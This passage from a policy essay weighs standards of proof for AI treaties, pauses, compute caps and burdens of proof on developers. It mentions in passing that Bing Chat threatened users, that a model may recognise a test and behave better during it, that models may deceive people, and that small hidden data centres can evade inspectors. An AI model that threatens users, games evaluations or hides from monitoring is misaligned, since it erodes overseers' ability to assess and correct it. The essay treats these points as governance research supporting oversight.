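Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can prevent anyone from finding it. Companies know most about their own models and choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also learn less about harms that are hard to measure. A good record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986.

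Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the United States Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 statement had company ties that it did not list. That is a good reason to read the statement carefully, but it doesn't show that its argument is wrong. Support for measures that would produce the evidence is a better test of whether people want evidence or delay.

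Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They say that limited knowledge can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing information. They propose fifteen measures, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

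Supporters of strong proof can accept most of this. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) describes a later paper by twenty scholars, including Bommasani, who said policy should help produce evidence faster so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments. Both groups would therefore let a government demand documents and tests without first proving danger, and both see some reason to wait for better evidence before a ban. Their positions are so far compatible with rising thresholds.

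A temporary pause is harder to classify because it stops a developer from training, as a substantive rule would, but is meant to establish the facts. If a pause needed evidence that would persuade a sceptic, the inspectors who found the undeclared training run would have had to let it continue while they examined the saved copies. That seems wrong when the pause is short and the developer appears to have broken a rule already.

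The demand for strong proof is much more persuasive for a lasting halt. Even then, Righetti's trial can test only a model that already exists, so a government can't use it to decide whether to let a company start training the next one.

### Safety shown first

A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must show the regulator that the reactor will be safe enough, and the regulator can refuse permission without proving that it would melt down. Miotti (2023) proposes the same rule for AI in *Taking control*. Above a certain amount of computation, developers would have to give regulators "affirmative evidence" that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low, and government inspectors would check it. Developers that could not provide this evidence would not be allowed to proceed.

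The case for this reversed burden is strongest if a mistake could be final, because the proof of danger might be a catastrophe that nobody survives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, argues in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that nobody should build a system that could cause extinction without "justified confidence" that the outcome will be good. Another reason to put the burden on the developer is that the developer chooses to take the risk and knows the system best.

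Reversing the burden of proof would also change what companies spend money on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the likelihood of losing control of AI as especially contested, but warns that if the risk is substantial, dealing with it will require much work in advance. Companies would have a strong reason to do that work if they could not build the next model without it.

The Rome Statute forbids reversing the burden of proof against an accused person. That objection is weaker when a company must show that its AI is safe, because a company that fails to get permission loses a project and nobody goes to prison.

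#### What would a developer have to show?

Miotti suggests that companies might show that they understand how their system reaches its conclusions, that they can prevent it from ever producing certain content, and that it cannot deceive people on its own initiative. They might also show that getting around its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. But these are only examples, and Miotti admits that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

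This admission leads to the main objection, that a burden nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Tests won't solve the problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, notes that small changes to a test's wording can greatly change a model's score, and that nobody can list every way AI might cause harm. The UK's AI institute has said that its own evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

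Miotti replies that the law should treat AI as it treats other dangerous technologies, and that developers who can't yet show their most advanced systems are safe should not be building them. Miotti also suggests borrowing the numerical risk limits of the nuclear industry, where the American regulator set the acceptable increase in cancer rates near a plant at 0.1 per cent. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risks partly from how often pumps and valves have failed, and nobody has comparable records for an AI system more capable than any before it.

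However, the burden is harder to meet for more capable models. Developers can already write a safety case, a structured argument that a product's risks stay below a set limit. For a weak model, they can argue that it lacks the abilities needed to cause serious harm. That argument stops working as models become more capable, and the developer then has to show that the safeguards are reliable or that the model will not misuse its abilities. *Affirmative safety* (2024) draws on practice in other high-risk fields to suggest how regulators might apply the idea to advanced AI, but Scholefield and colleagues say the research it relies on is at an early stage.

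Reversing the burden of proof also does not settle which standard of proof developers must meet. Hardly any advanced model would pass if developers had to prove safety beyond reasonable doubt, but most might if developers needed only reasonable grounds to believe that a model was safe. "Justified confidence" and "affirmative evidence" could refer to either standard. People who want to reverse the burden therefore also need to set thresholds, which they could raise as models become more capable.

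#### Pause orders and switched-off chips

Two clauses in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues show how a reversed burden might work. Under Article IV, a country must report any training run above a certain size before it starts. Inspectors from the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, and the article sets no standard of proof for a refusal.

Once training begins, the treaty's technical agency can order a pause if monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause can cover one run or a whole class of runs, and lasts until the agency "deems it safe" to continue. The agency therefore needs some evidence to impose a pause, but any remaining doubt about safety is then enough to keep it in place.

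"Worrisome" is a very low threshold, arguably lower than reasonable grounds. That is defensible for a pause of a few days, while inspectors find out whether an alarming test result was a fluke, but Article IV sets no time limit. Under the draft, emergency changes to the limits on training expire after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them, and the same rule would suit pause orders. The United States and China could also each block a pause imposed on them, because both sit on the Council and any member can veto the agency's decisions.

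Under Article VII, inspectors would monitor large groups of chips with cameras, power measurements and reruns of the operator's declared work. If the agency decided that these methods could not give "sufficient assurance" that the chips were doing nothing forbidden, the operator would have to switch them off, even if nobody suspected the operator of anything. Inspectors would check that the chips stayed off.

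This burden is easier to meet than proving a model safe, since an operator only has to show what the chips are doing. It also suits rival governments, since each would otherwise worry that the other was training a model in a building it could not inspect. But an operator that cooperated fully could still fail to meet the burden if the monitoring technology was not good enough. Hospitals and businesses that used those chips to run permitted models would then lose them too. Barnett supports strict limits on AI, but *The Closing Window* (2026) treats switching off chips as a last resort for this reason.

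The draft allows milder measures. For example, the agency could slow the connections between chips so that the chips could still serve customers but not train a large model. Article VII does not require the agency to try milder measures first, but a treaty could add that condition, much as the Court's judges can order an arrest only if it appears necessary.

#### When a company cannot rule out a danger

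Some companies apply a milder version of the reversed burden to themselves. They keep offering a model they have doubts about, but add safeguards until the doubts are gone. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, the company had not found the model dangerous enough to require these protections, but could not rule out that it was.

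The protections made it harder to steal the model and to get its help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that the model had not reached the relevant threshold. Its report on the measures, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explains that the company began work on them early, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

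A "cannot rule out" rule makes good use of the tests that Righetti criticises. If a model fails an easy test of dangerous knowledge, the company can release it with ordinary protections. If the model passes, the company adds safeguards even though nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. This is reasonable when the safeguards are fairly cheap and easy to remove. But if the same rule were used to justify a lasting halt, it would stop almost every advanced model, because tests can seldom exclude a danger completely.

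Miotti complained in 2023 that company policies treated AI as safe until auditors proved otherwise. Anthropic's decision partly answers this, because the company acted without proof that its model was dangerous. It doesn't answer Miotti's other complaint, that companies judge their own compliance. Anthropic wrote the rule, decided that Opus 4 might have reached one threshold, and decided that the model did not need the next level of protection. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accuses the company of weakening its promises. An AI agreement could keep the rule and let an outside body apply it.

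### Fixed limits

Before training a model, developers cannot reliably predict what it will be able to do, but they can estimate how much arithmetic the training will take. Researchers call this amount training compute and measure it in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so several proposed treaties would ban training above a set amount.

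Under such a ban, an agency doesn't have to prove that a particular model is dangerous, just as the police can fine a speeding driver without proving that anyone was at risk. It doesn't have to prove the developer's intent either. The draft by Scher and colleagues states that anyone who carries out unauthorised AI development beyond its limits "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. At the Court, the attempt to infer al-Bashir's intentions from his government's conduct took two years of litigation. A numerical limit also leaves governments less room to argue about words such as "dangerous". In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to one that banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons.

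#### Why do the figures differ?

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose the same figure. Scholefield and colleagues compare other proposals, including those of Tolga Bilge, the campaign group PauseAI, and Robert Trager and colleagues, with figures that governments and legislators have used.

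| Proposal or law | Training compute (operations) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ | Regulation; the developer must show that it is following safeguards |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| | 10²³ | Ban on further training of models that predate the treaty |
| | 10²⁴ | Ban on all training |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train |
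| | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Ban without exceptions |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Regulation |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Regulation |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Stricter rules for models "with systemic risk" |
| President Biden's executive order (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10²⁶ | Safety duties for developers |

In the table, bans start at lower figures than duties to file reports because the proposals have different aims. The American measures were meant to cover only the very largest models. Miotti and Scher and colleagues want to stop well before models become dangerous, and nobody knows how much computing that would take, so they chose a figure that many companies had already passed. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues point out that governments have set limits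 below existing levels before. In 1922, a naval treaty obliged the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The lower limits have more practical explanations. Sixteen H100s, a common type of AI chip, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Those sixteen chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed even the 10²² limit by accident. The 10²³ limit is for models that already exist. Developers have published many of these models and nobody can recall them, but a treaty could prevent anyone from greatly improving them.

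A limit on computation that was cautious in 2023 could be reckless a few years later, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation. Barnett collects estimates of this saving that range from a factor of three to a factor of sixty a year. At those rates, a developer that stayed within 10²⁴ operations could, after two years, match a model that had once needed between 9 × 10²⁴ and 3.6 × 10²⁷.

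Even identical limits may allow different amounts of computing. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, which use more digits, while Scher and colleagues count either 16-bit operations or operations in the format the developer used, whichever total is higher. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit format would break Scher and colleagues' treaty. Under Miotti's, the developer's lawyers could argue that two 16-bit operations equal one 32-bit operation, which would halve the count to 0.75 × 10²⁴ and make the run legal.

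#### A number that goes out of date

The main objection to fixed limits is that the size of a training run is a poor measure of danger. A large model for designing medicines might be harmless, while a small model trained with better methods might be dangerous. Finke (2026) adds in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on computation alone would not stop progress, because better data and methods would continue to improve models below the limit.

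Casper and colleagues defend size limits, but mostly for process rules, where a badly placed limit makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues consider that burden negligible compared with the risks. For substantive rules, they want a careful comparison of costs and benefits, although they accept that size may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models well. Their defence therefore supports a duty to register large training runs much more strongly than it supports a ban on them.

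Supporters of a ban reply that it can change with the technology. Miotti's treaty would have governments review the limit at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and would allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. These provisions are sensible, but they bring back judgments about danger, because someone has to decide how far to lower the limit, which research to forbid and which medical model is safe enough for an exception. Still, the agency can make most of these decisions in advance and for everyone, which is better than making them during a dispute with one company.

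#### Proving that a run crossed the limit

Even with a fixed limit, someone has to prove that a developer broke it. Suppose inspectors learn from sales and electricity records that a company ran 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days. At full speed, the chips could have done about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit format, but chips seldom reach full speed. At 50 per cent of full speed, the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁴, above the limit, but at 30 per cent it would be 0.8 × 10²⁴, below it. The company might also have trained several smaller models, or used the chips to serve customers for half the month.

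These records would give the inspectors reasonable grounds to believe that the company had crossed the limit. To prove this beyond reasonable doubt, they would need the computer logs or the saved copies of the model. The Court's thresholds therefore apply quite naturally to a size limit.

Small, hidden data centres are the hardest cases. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, about 400 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month, and they would have cost roughly $12.5 million in 2025. According to the draft's commentary, a data centre with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, but one with 1,000 might not be. Inspectors looking for 400 chips might have to rely on an employee's report, which would be open to doubt.

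Article IV of the draft requires a government that "discovers" a forbidden run to report it and halt it, and the run can resume only if the agency approves. The article does not specify how sure the government must be for this duty to apply, so a government that wanted to protect its own company could claim that it was still checking. The treaty could prevent this by requiring a report as soon as there were reasonable grounds to believe a run was forbidden, and a temporary pause while inspectors looked for the rest of the proof.

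#### Lifting the limit

Few supporters of a limit want it to last forever. Miotti's treaty would let an international agency lift the ban once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Lifting a fixed limit would therefore require deciding what counts as showing that AI is safe, just as a reversed burden would.

Finke examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set specific conditions for ending a pause. The easiest conditions to check, such as a date, are weak evidence that AI has become safer. A council of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might disagree with its view of the risks. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for continuing development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

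A limit set for a fixed period gives the organisation time to learn what would count as evidence of safety, which nobody can specify today. The treaty would still have to say what happens if its members cannot agree when the period ends. If the limit then stays in place, developers bear the burden of proof, and if it lapses, the burden falls on the governments that want to keep it.

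## How the costs of error should set each threshold

Supporters of strong proof and people who want developers to show safety first disagree about which error is worse. If they agreed on how bad each error would be, they could calculate the threshold with a short formula.

### From two costs to one threshold

The formula uses three quantities:

- **p** is the probability that the danger is real, given the evidence so far. In a trial, it is the probability that the accused is guilty.
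- **C** is the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to act than to hold back if there is no danger.
- **L** is the cost of a missed danger, meaning how much worse it is to hold back than to act if the danger is real.

Acting is a mistake only if there is no danger. The probability of that is 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C. Holding back is a mistake only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is p × L. A decision-maker should act when holding back has the higher expected cost:

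1. p × L > (1 − p) × C
2. p × L > C − p × C
3. p × (C + L) > C
4. p > C / (C + L)

The threshold is therefore C / (C + L). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, roughly the standard in most civil cases. Walen (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, credits the equations behind the formula to John Kaplan and Alan Cullison, who published them in law reviews in 1968 and 1969.

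The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that multiplying both by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged, so high stakes alone do not justify a high one.

### Three worked cases

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, C is 10 and L is 1, and the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. That is close to the average American federal judges gave for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

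Other people have chosen very different ratios. The medieval philosopher Maimonides preferred acquitting a thousand guilty people to executing one innocent person, which gives a threshold of 99.9 per cent. Bismarck reportedly thought it better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one guilty person to escape, which gives 9 per cent. Somebody has to judge how bad each error is relative to the other before the formula can convert that judgment into a threshold.

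The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that the numbers of guilty people freed and innocent people convicted depend on how the probabilities of guilt vary among the people on trial. A threshold of 91 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a court will free ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. If the evidence made guilt or innocence almost certain in every case, the court would make few errors of either kind.

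For a cheap inquiry, suppose answering an AI agency's letter costs a company $50,000, and ignoring a genuine warning costs $5 million in lost evidence and delay. The threshold for sending the letter is then about a 1 per cent chance that the warning is genuine. A specific report from one employee would normally be enough to meet it.

Suppose a lasting halt to a harmless project would cost its developer and customers $10 billion. If the worst plausible outcome of letting a dangerous project continue is a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage, the threshold for a lasting halt is 10/15, or 67 per cent. If that outcome is a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the threshold is 10/10,010, or about 0.1 per cent.

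| Decision | Cost of a false alarm (C) | Cost of a missed danger (L) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Inquiry | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| AI halt, if the possible harm is moderate | $10 billion | $5 billion | 67% |
| AI halt, if the possible harm is vast | $10 billion | $10 trillion | 0.1% |

### When the possible harm is vast

The ICC requires its strongest evidence for its harshest measure. Under the formula, however, an agency that feared a catastrophe could close a project at one-tenth the probability it would need to send a letter about a smaller problem.

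A letter about the catastrophe itself would still have a lower threshold than a halt, because an unnecessary letter does less harm. The letter's threshold would be about one in 200 million. Almost any suspicion would pass all the thresholds at once, and the agency would have little reason to go through the steps in order.

It would also halt many harmless projects. Of every 1,000 halted on evidence that just met the 0.1 per cent threshold, about 999 would be harmless. Under the formula, this is acceptable because the 999 mistaken halts would cost $9.99 trillion, slightly less than the catastrophe prevented by the one correct halt.

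The same problem arises in criminal law. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, imagines that murderers often reoffend and that long sentences effectively deter and reform them. A court that considered only consequences might then require less proof for murder than for petty theft, which Ross finds perverse. This seems less perverse when the decision is whether to permit something. Kaplow notes that an examiner should be more confident of a driver's safety before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary licence. People who want to reverse the burden of proof for advanced AI see it as a similar question of permission.

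There are three main replies to the argument for halting AI on slight evidence.

#### A long halt is expensive

The $10 billion cost was for one project. If a halt to all advanced training left a $100 trillion world economy 1 per cent smaller for five years, it would cost $5 trillion. With a possible harm of $10 trillion, the threshold would then be 33 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The cost could be higher or lower, since nobody knows what the models that were never trained would have done for medicine or economic growth.

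How much a country loses by pausing also depends on what its rivals do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race to build superintelligence or pause, and works out how bad losing control of it would have to be before each would prefer to pause. The answer depends on the gap between their abilities and on whether the other state also pauses. In some cases both states expect a race to end in ruin but race anyway, because each is more afraid of letting the other get ahead. An agreement that made both pause would remove much of the loss from pausing.

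This reply is much weaker if the possible harm is human extinction. Even at $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would amount to $80,000 trillion. The threshold for a halt costing $5 trillion would then be about 0.006 per cent.

#### Nobody can measure such small probabilities

Walen thinks that judges and jurors can tell evidence that makes guilt about 50 per cent likely from evidence that makes it 70 or 90 per cent likely, but can't tell 90 per cent from 95. Telling a probability of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent is much harder, yet in the example that difference would decide whether a $10 billion project could continue. Tests of dangerous abilities are too unreliable to distinguish these two probabilities. Assuming a worse disaster also lowers the threshold, even when there is no new evidence.

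But a poor estimate is not necessarily too high. If the probability is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, the average is about 0.5 per cent, five times the threshold for a halt. Uncertainty of this kind is a good reason to investigate the danger rather than ignore it.

#### Rivals could exploit a low threshold

A government could easily produce slight evidence, such as an anonymous tip or a misleading test result, to hold back a foreign competitor. Kaplow argues that a high threshold makes it harder for officials to prosecute a regime's political opponents, and adds that officials can abuse civil cases against companies in much the same way. Finke warns that someone could deliberately cause AI incidents to keep limits on AI in place.

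The formula already allows for this in principle, because an accusation that a rival would have made whether or not the project was dangerous should not raise p at all. But an agency often couldn't tell whether an accusation was of this kind. An agreement could therefore set a minimum probability for a lasting halt, however large the alleged harm, although the agency would then sometimes have to let a dangerous project continue. Kaplow sees a similar difficulty in criminal law, where nobody can identify the abusive prosecutions in advance and a high threshold for all cases also protects guilty defendants.

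### What an agency can learn from a pause

A short pause is often better than either a lasting halt or no action, because the agency can learn more before it decides and can lift the pause if the fear proves unfounded. A developer can usually resume training from a saved copy of the model after a sixty-day pause, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. A long halt is harder to undo than a pause, since engineers find other jobs, chips become outdated and competitors catch up.

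#### A numerical example

Suppose a project has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. A mistaken halt would cost $10 billion and a missed danger $100 billion, so the threshold for a halt is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. If a halt were the only option, the agency would have to let training continue.

Now suppose the agency can order a pause and run tests, at a total cost of $300 million. The tests raise an alarm for 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones. An alarm would raise the probability of danger from 5 to 32 per cent, and the agency should then order a halt. Without an alarm, the probability would fall to 0.6 per cent, and training should resume.

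| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Let training continue | 5% × $100 billion = $5 billion |
| Halt at once | 95% × $10 billion = $9.5 billion |
| Pause, test and then decide | $0.3 billion + $0.95 billion + $0.5 billion = $1.75 billion |

In the last row, the $0.95 billion is the expected cost of halting a harmless project after a false alarm, and the $0.5 billion is the expected cost of a danger that the tests miss.

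Repeating the calculation for other probabilities shows that a pause is the best choice when the chance of danger is between about 1.4 and 46 per cent. Below that range the agency should let training continue, and above it the agency should order an immediate halt. The option of a pause therefore raises the threshold for an immediate halt from 9 per cent to 46. Applying the formula's reasoning to three choices instead of two restores the rising order of the Court's thresholds.

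A pause doesn't fully solve the problem of vast harm. If a missed danger would cost $10 trillion, the same pause would raise the threshold for an immediate halt only from 0.1 to about 0.9 per cent, because tests that miss one dangerous model in ten would leave too much risk. An agency facing such a danger would need better tests or a safer pause.

#### Why an extension needs more evidence

A pause is worth its cost only if the agency might learn something that would change its decision. If the tests raised an alarm equally often for dangerous and harmless models, the agency would learn nothing from them, and the whole $300 million would be wasted.

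*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a similar choice for a laboratory that does safety research while it pauses development. The research makes later development safer, but existing systems remain dangerous in the meantime. With the model's starting values, the gain from the first month is about fifty times the added exposure. Each further month reduces the danger by less than the one before. If the research achieves nothing, waiting only adds exposure.

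As a pause goes on, its benefits tend to shrink and its costs tend to grow, because customers leave and staff lose patience. Suppose that extending the pause in the example would cost $1 billion. Suppose also that the best tests are finished, and that the remaining ones flag 60 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of harmless ones. Extending the pause would then be worthwhile only if the chance of danger was above about 6 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for the first pause. Before extending a pause, the agency should also have to name the tests it still wants to run and say which results would lead it to let training resume.

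These percentages are low because, in the example, a missed danger does ten times as much harm as a mistaken halt. Protection against abuse is a reason to set the real thresholds higher, particularly for an extension, because by then inspectors have had time to look for better evidence.

Some legal scholars would apply a similar idea to punishment. *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* (Teichman, 2018) sets out a theory of criminal law in which a sanction's severity depends on the strength of the evidence. Ross describes older European courts that imposed lighter "extraordinary" punishments when they were only fairly confident of guilt. Those punishments could still include exile, which is severe treatment for someone who may be innocent. An AI agency should therefore use a pause to learn about a danger, not as a lesser penalty for a breach it cannot prove.

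### What the formula leaves out

#### Thresholds change behaviour

Kaplow objects mainly that ordinary thinking about standards of proof takes people's behaviour as given. A low threshold for penalties deters more wrongdoing, but it also discourages useful work by people who fear a mistaken penalty. Kaplow would set the threshold by comparing those two effects. The result could be far from any familiar standard, because it doesn't directly depend on how likely the person in court is to be guilty.

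Raising the threshold can even increase the number of innocent people whom courts punish. If weaker deterrence leads to more crimes, the police will open more investigations, and some will put the wrong person on trial.

AI developers would react to thresholds too. If one worrying result in a company's own safety tests could lead to a halt, the company would have a reason to run fewer tests, and the agency would lose some of its best evidence. A very low threshold might also lead cautious companies to abandon harmless research and reckless ones to hide their research.

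Kaplow accepts that directly weighing harms against benefits is appropriate for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug or a merger. A halt to prevent a dangerous model is mostly this kind of decision. If it follows a breach of the rules, it also deters other developers, just as taking away a drunk driver's licence protects the public and deters other drivers. Kaplow would count both effects in such mixed cases. The formula is therefore a better guide to the standard of proof for danger than for a breach.

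#### Probability may not be enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known puzzle in which 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and no evidence shows which one took no part. Any prisoner chosen at random is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, which is well above Blackstone's threshold, but most people think a court should not convict on that basis.

A similar case could arise for AI. If inspectors had searched 20 of a country's large data centres and found undeclared training in 19, they would have strong grounds to inspect the next one. It would be harder to justify a lasting halt there before anyone had looked inside, even if the probability of undeclared training was 95 per cent. One explanation is that the agency could easily have obtained direct evidence but had not. Some legal scholars hold that a court needs reasonably complete evidence as well as a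 high probability. It would be sensible to require this before a halt, but not before an inspection, because the purpose of an inspection is to gather the missing evidence.

#### Rights and blame

Many philosophers think the high standard in criminal trials protects a right, so no calculation of costs should lower it. Such a calculation could lower it a long way. The philosopher Larry Laudan estimated that each wrongful acquittal of a violent criminal allows an average of seven more violent crimes. If a wrongful conviction is as bad as those seven crimes together, the formula gives a threshold of 50 per cent. If it is only half as bad, the threshold is 33 per cent, and courts would convict people who were probably innocent. Other scholars have strongly criticised Laudan's statistics, but the philosophers' objection doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

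Walen replies that protecting the public counts as a reason to punish someone only after the state has established that the person deserves punishment. Until then, the court may weigh only the value of giving a guilty person what they deserve against the wrong of punishing an innocent one. Walen thinks the wrong matters much more, so the standard of proof should be high, though not as high as possible.

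Ross reaches a similar conclusion from the idea of blame. When a court convicts someone, it tells the community that the person deserves blame, so the evidence must be strong enough for people to believe the person is guilty. Quarantining someone doesn't imply blame. Ross thinks it might be acceptable to confine people who have a 50 per cent chance of carrying a deadly, highly contagious disease, but not to punish people on the same odds of guilt.

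Stopping a training run because it may be dangerous is more like a quarantine than a conviction. The agency need not blame anyone, and neither a company nor a state can go to prison. Ross suggests that even in civil cases, failing to identify mass pollution may be worse than making a company improve its practices unnecessarily. The rights that justify a threshold of around 90 per cent in a murder trial therefore give little reason to require the same threshold for a pause. Those rights would matter if the agreement let courts imprison executives, who should have the same protection as anyone else accused of a crime.

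The illustrative scheme required an agency to prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt before it could order a lasting halt. An accused person has a right to that standard, but a company has no comparable right. The better reasons for the standard are that it guards against abuse by rival governments and that inspectors with access to the computer logs can often meet it. If a developer has destroyed its logs, the second reason no longer applies, and the agreement could let the panel order a halt on substantial grounds to believe there was a breach.

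## Whether danger can be proved in time, and who may act on the finding

A well-chosen threshold does little good if the evidence arrives after the danger, or if no government acts on the finding. The Court has struggled with both problems, and both would be harder for an AI agency that had to rely on forecasts.

### Past acts, present abilities and forecasts

An accusation against an AI developer can combine claims about the past, the present and the future. The claim that a company trained a model in March without declaring it is about the past, like a charge of murder. The claim that the model can break into a bank's network is about the present. The claim that it will be able to do so after two more months of training, or that somebody will use it to rob a bank, is a forecast.

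The Court's thresholds work best for claims about past events, such as an undeclared training run. Inspectors can often prove such a run easily once they are inside the building, but finding the building may be harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, located data centres holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

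As developers need fewer chips to build a dangerous model, they can use smaller sites, which satellites may miss. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect searches for hidden sites to fail before tracking of new chips or monitoring of known sites does. A low threshold for opening an inquiry helps a little because it lets an agency follow weak leads, but no standard of proof helps with a site that nobody suspects.

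A test can more easily prove that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Breaking into a well-defended test network without help proves that a model can do it, but if the model fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its technical agency test permitted models, and its commentary warns that new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better.

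Rival governments would also have to trust the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that inspectors must be sure they have the right model, and that neither side should be able to steal the other's secrets during the test. Secure chips could help with both, but existing ones may not withstand an attack by a determined government. Even if engineers solve these problems, Scher and Thiergart warn, the science of testing models may not yet be advanced enough to establish many of the properties that matter.

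Under the illustrative scheme, a forecast needs only strong evidence of a real risk. For a model still in training, that evidence might be that successive saved copies succeeded at 5, then 20, then 45 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. A forecast that somebody will misuse the model is weaker, because it depends on people the agency cannot identify.

| Claim | Best evidence | Highest threshold the evidence is likely to meet |
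|---|---|---|
| The developer trained a model without declaring it | Logs, saved copies, employees' testimony | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| The model can do something dangerous now | A recorded test that other people can repeat | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| The model cannot do it | Repeated failures, trials with human users | Substantial grounds to believe |
| The model will be able to do it after more training | A trend across saved copies | Substantial grounds to believe there is a real risk |
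| Somebody will use the model to cause harm | Misuse of similar models | Reasonable grounds to believe there is a real risk |

An agency cannot treat proof of a breach as proof of danger. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can check that a developer kept to a computation limit, someone still has to work out whether the limit deals with the risk.

### The biology trial of 2026

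One trial shows how long it can take to get good evidence about a single dangerous ability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The beginners worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic material. The study is close to the trial that Righetti had proposed.

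The models made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. Of the people who had AI help, 5.2 per cent completed it, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, or about four people compared with five. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into capable virologists. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because few people in either group succeeded. Even if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten.

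The participants did their laboratory work in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. By then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all released stronger models. A developer that cited the trial to defend its latest model would have been relying on a test of older ones. As models improve, evidence of safety goes out of date faster than evidence of danger. If the older models had helped beginners a great deal, newer ones probably would too, but the older models' failure to do so is much weaker evidence that newer ones would also fail.

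A sixty-day pause is too short to plan, run and analyse such a trial. An agency could instead run trials continuously and add new models as they appear, so it would already know the trend when a dispute began.

Quicker tests have their own weaknesses. A model may recognise a test and behave better during it than in ordinary use. The developer also holds most of the evidence, chooses many of the tests and decides which results to publish. Inspectors would therefore need access to the model at times the developer did not choose, and records of ordinary use to compare with the test results.

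### Days instead of years

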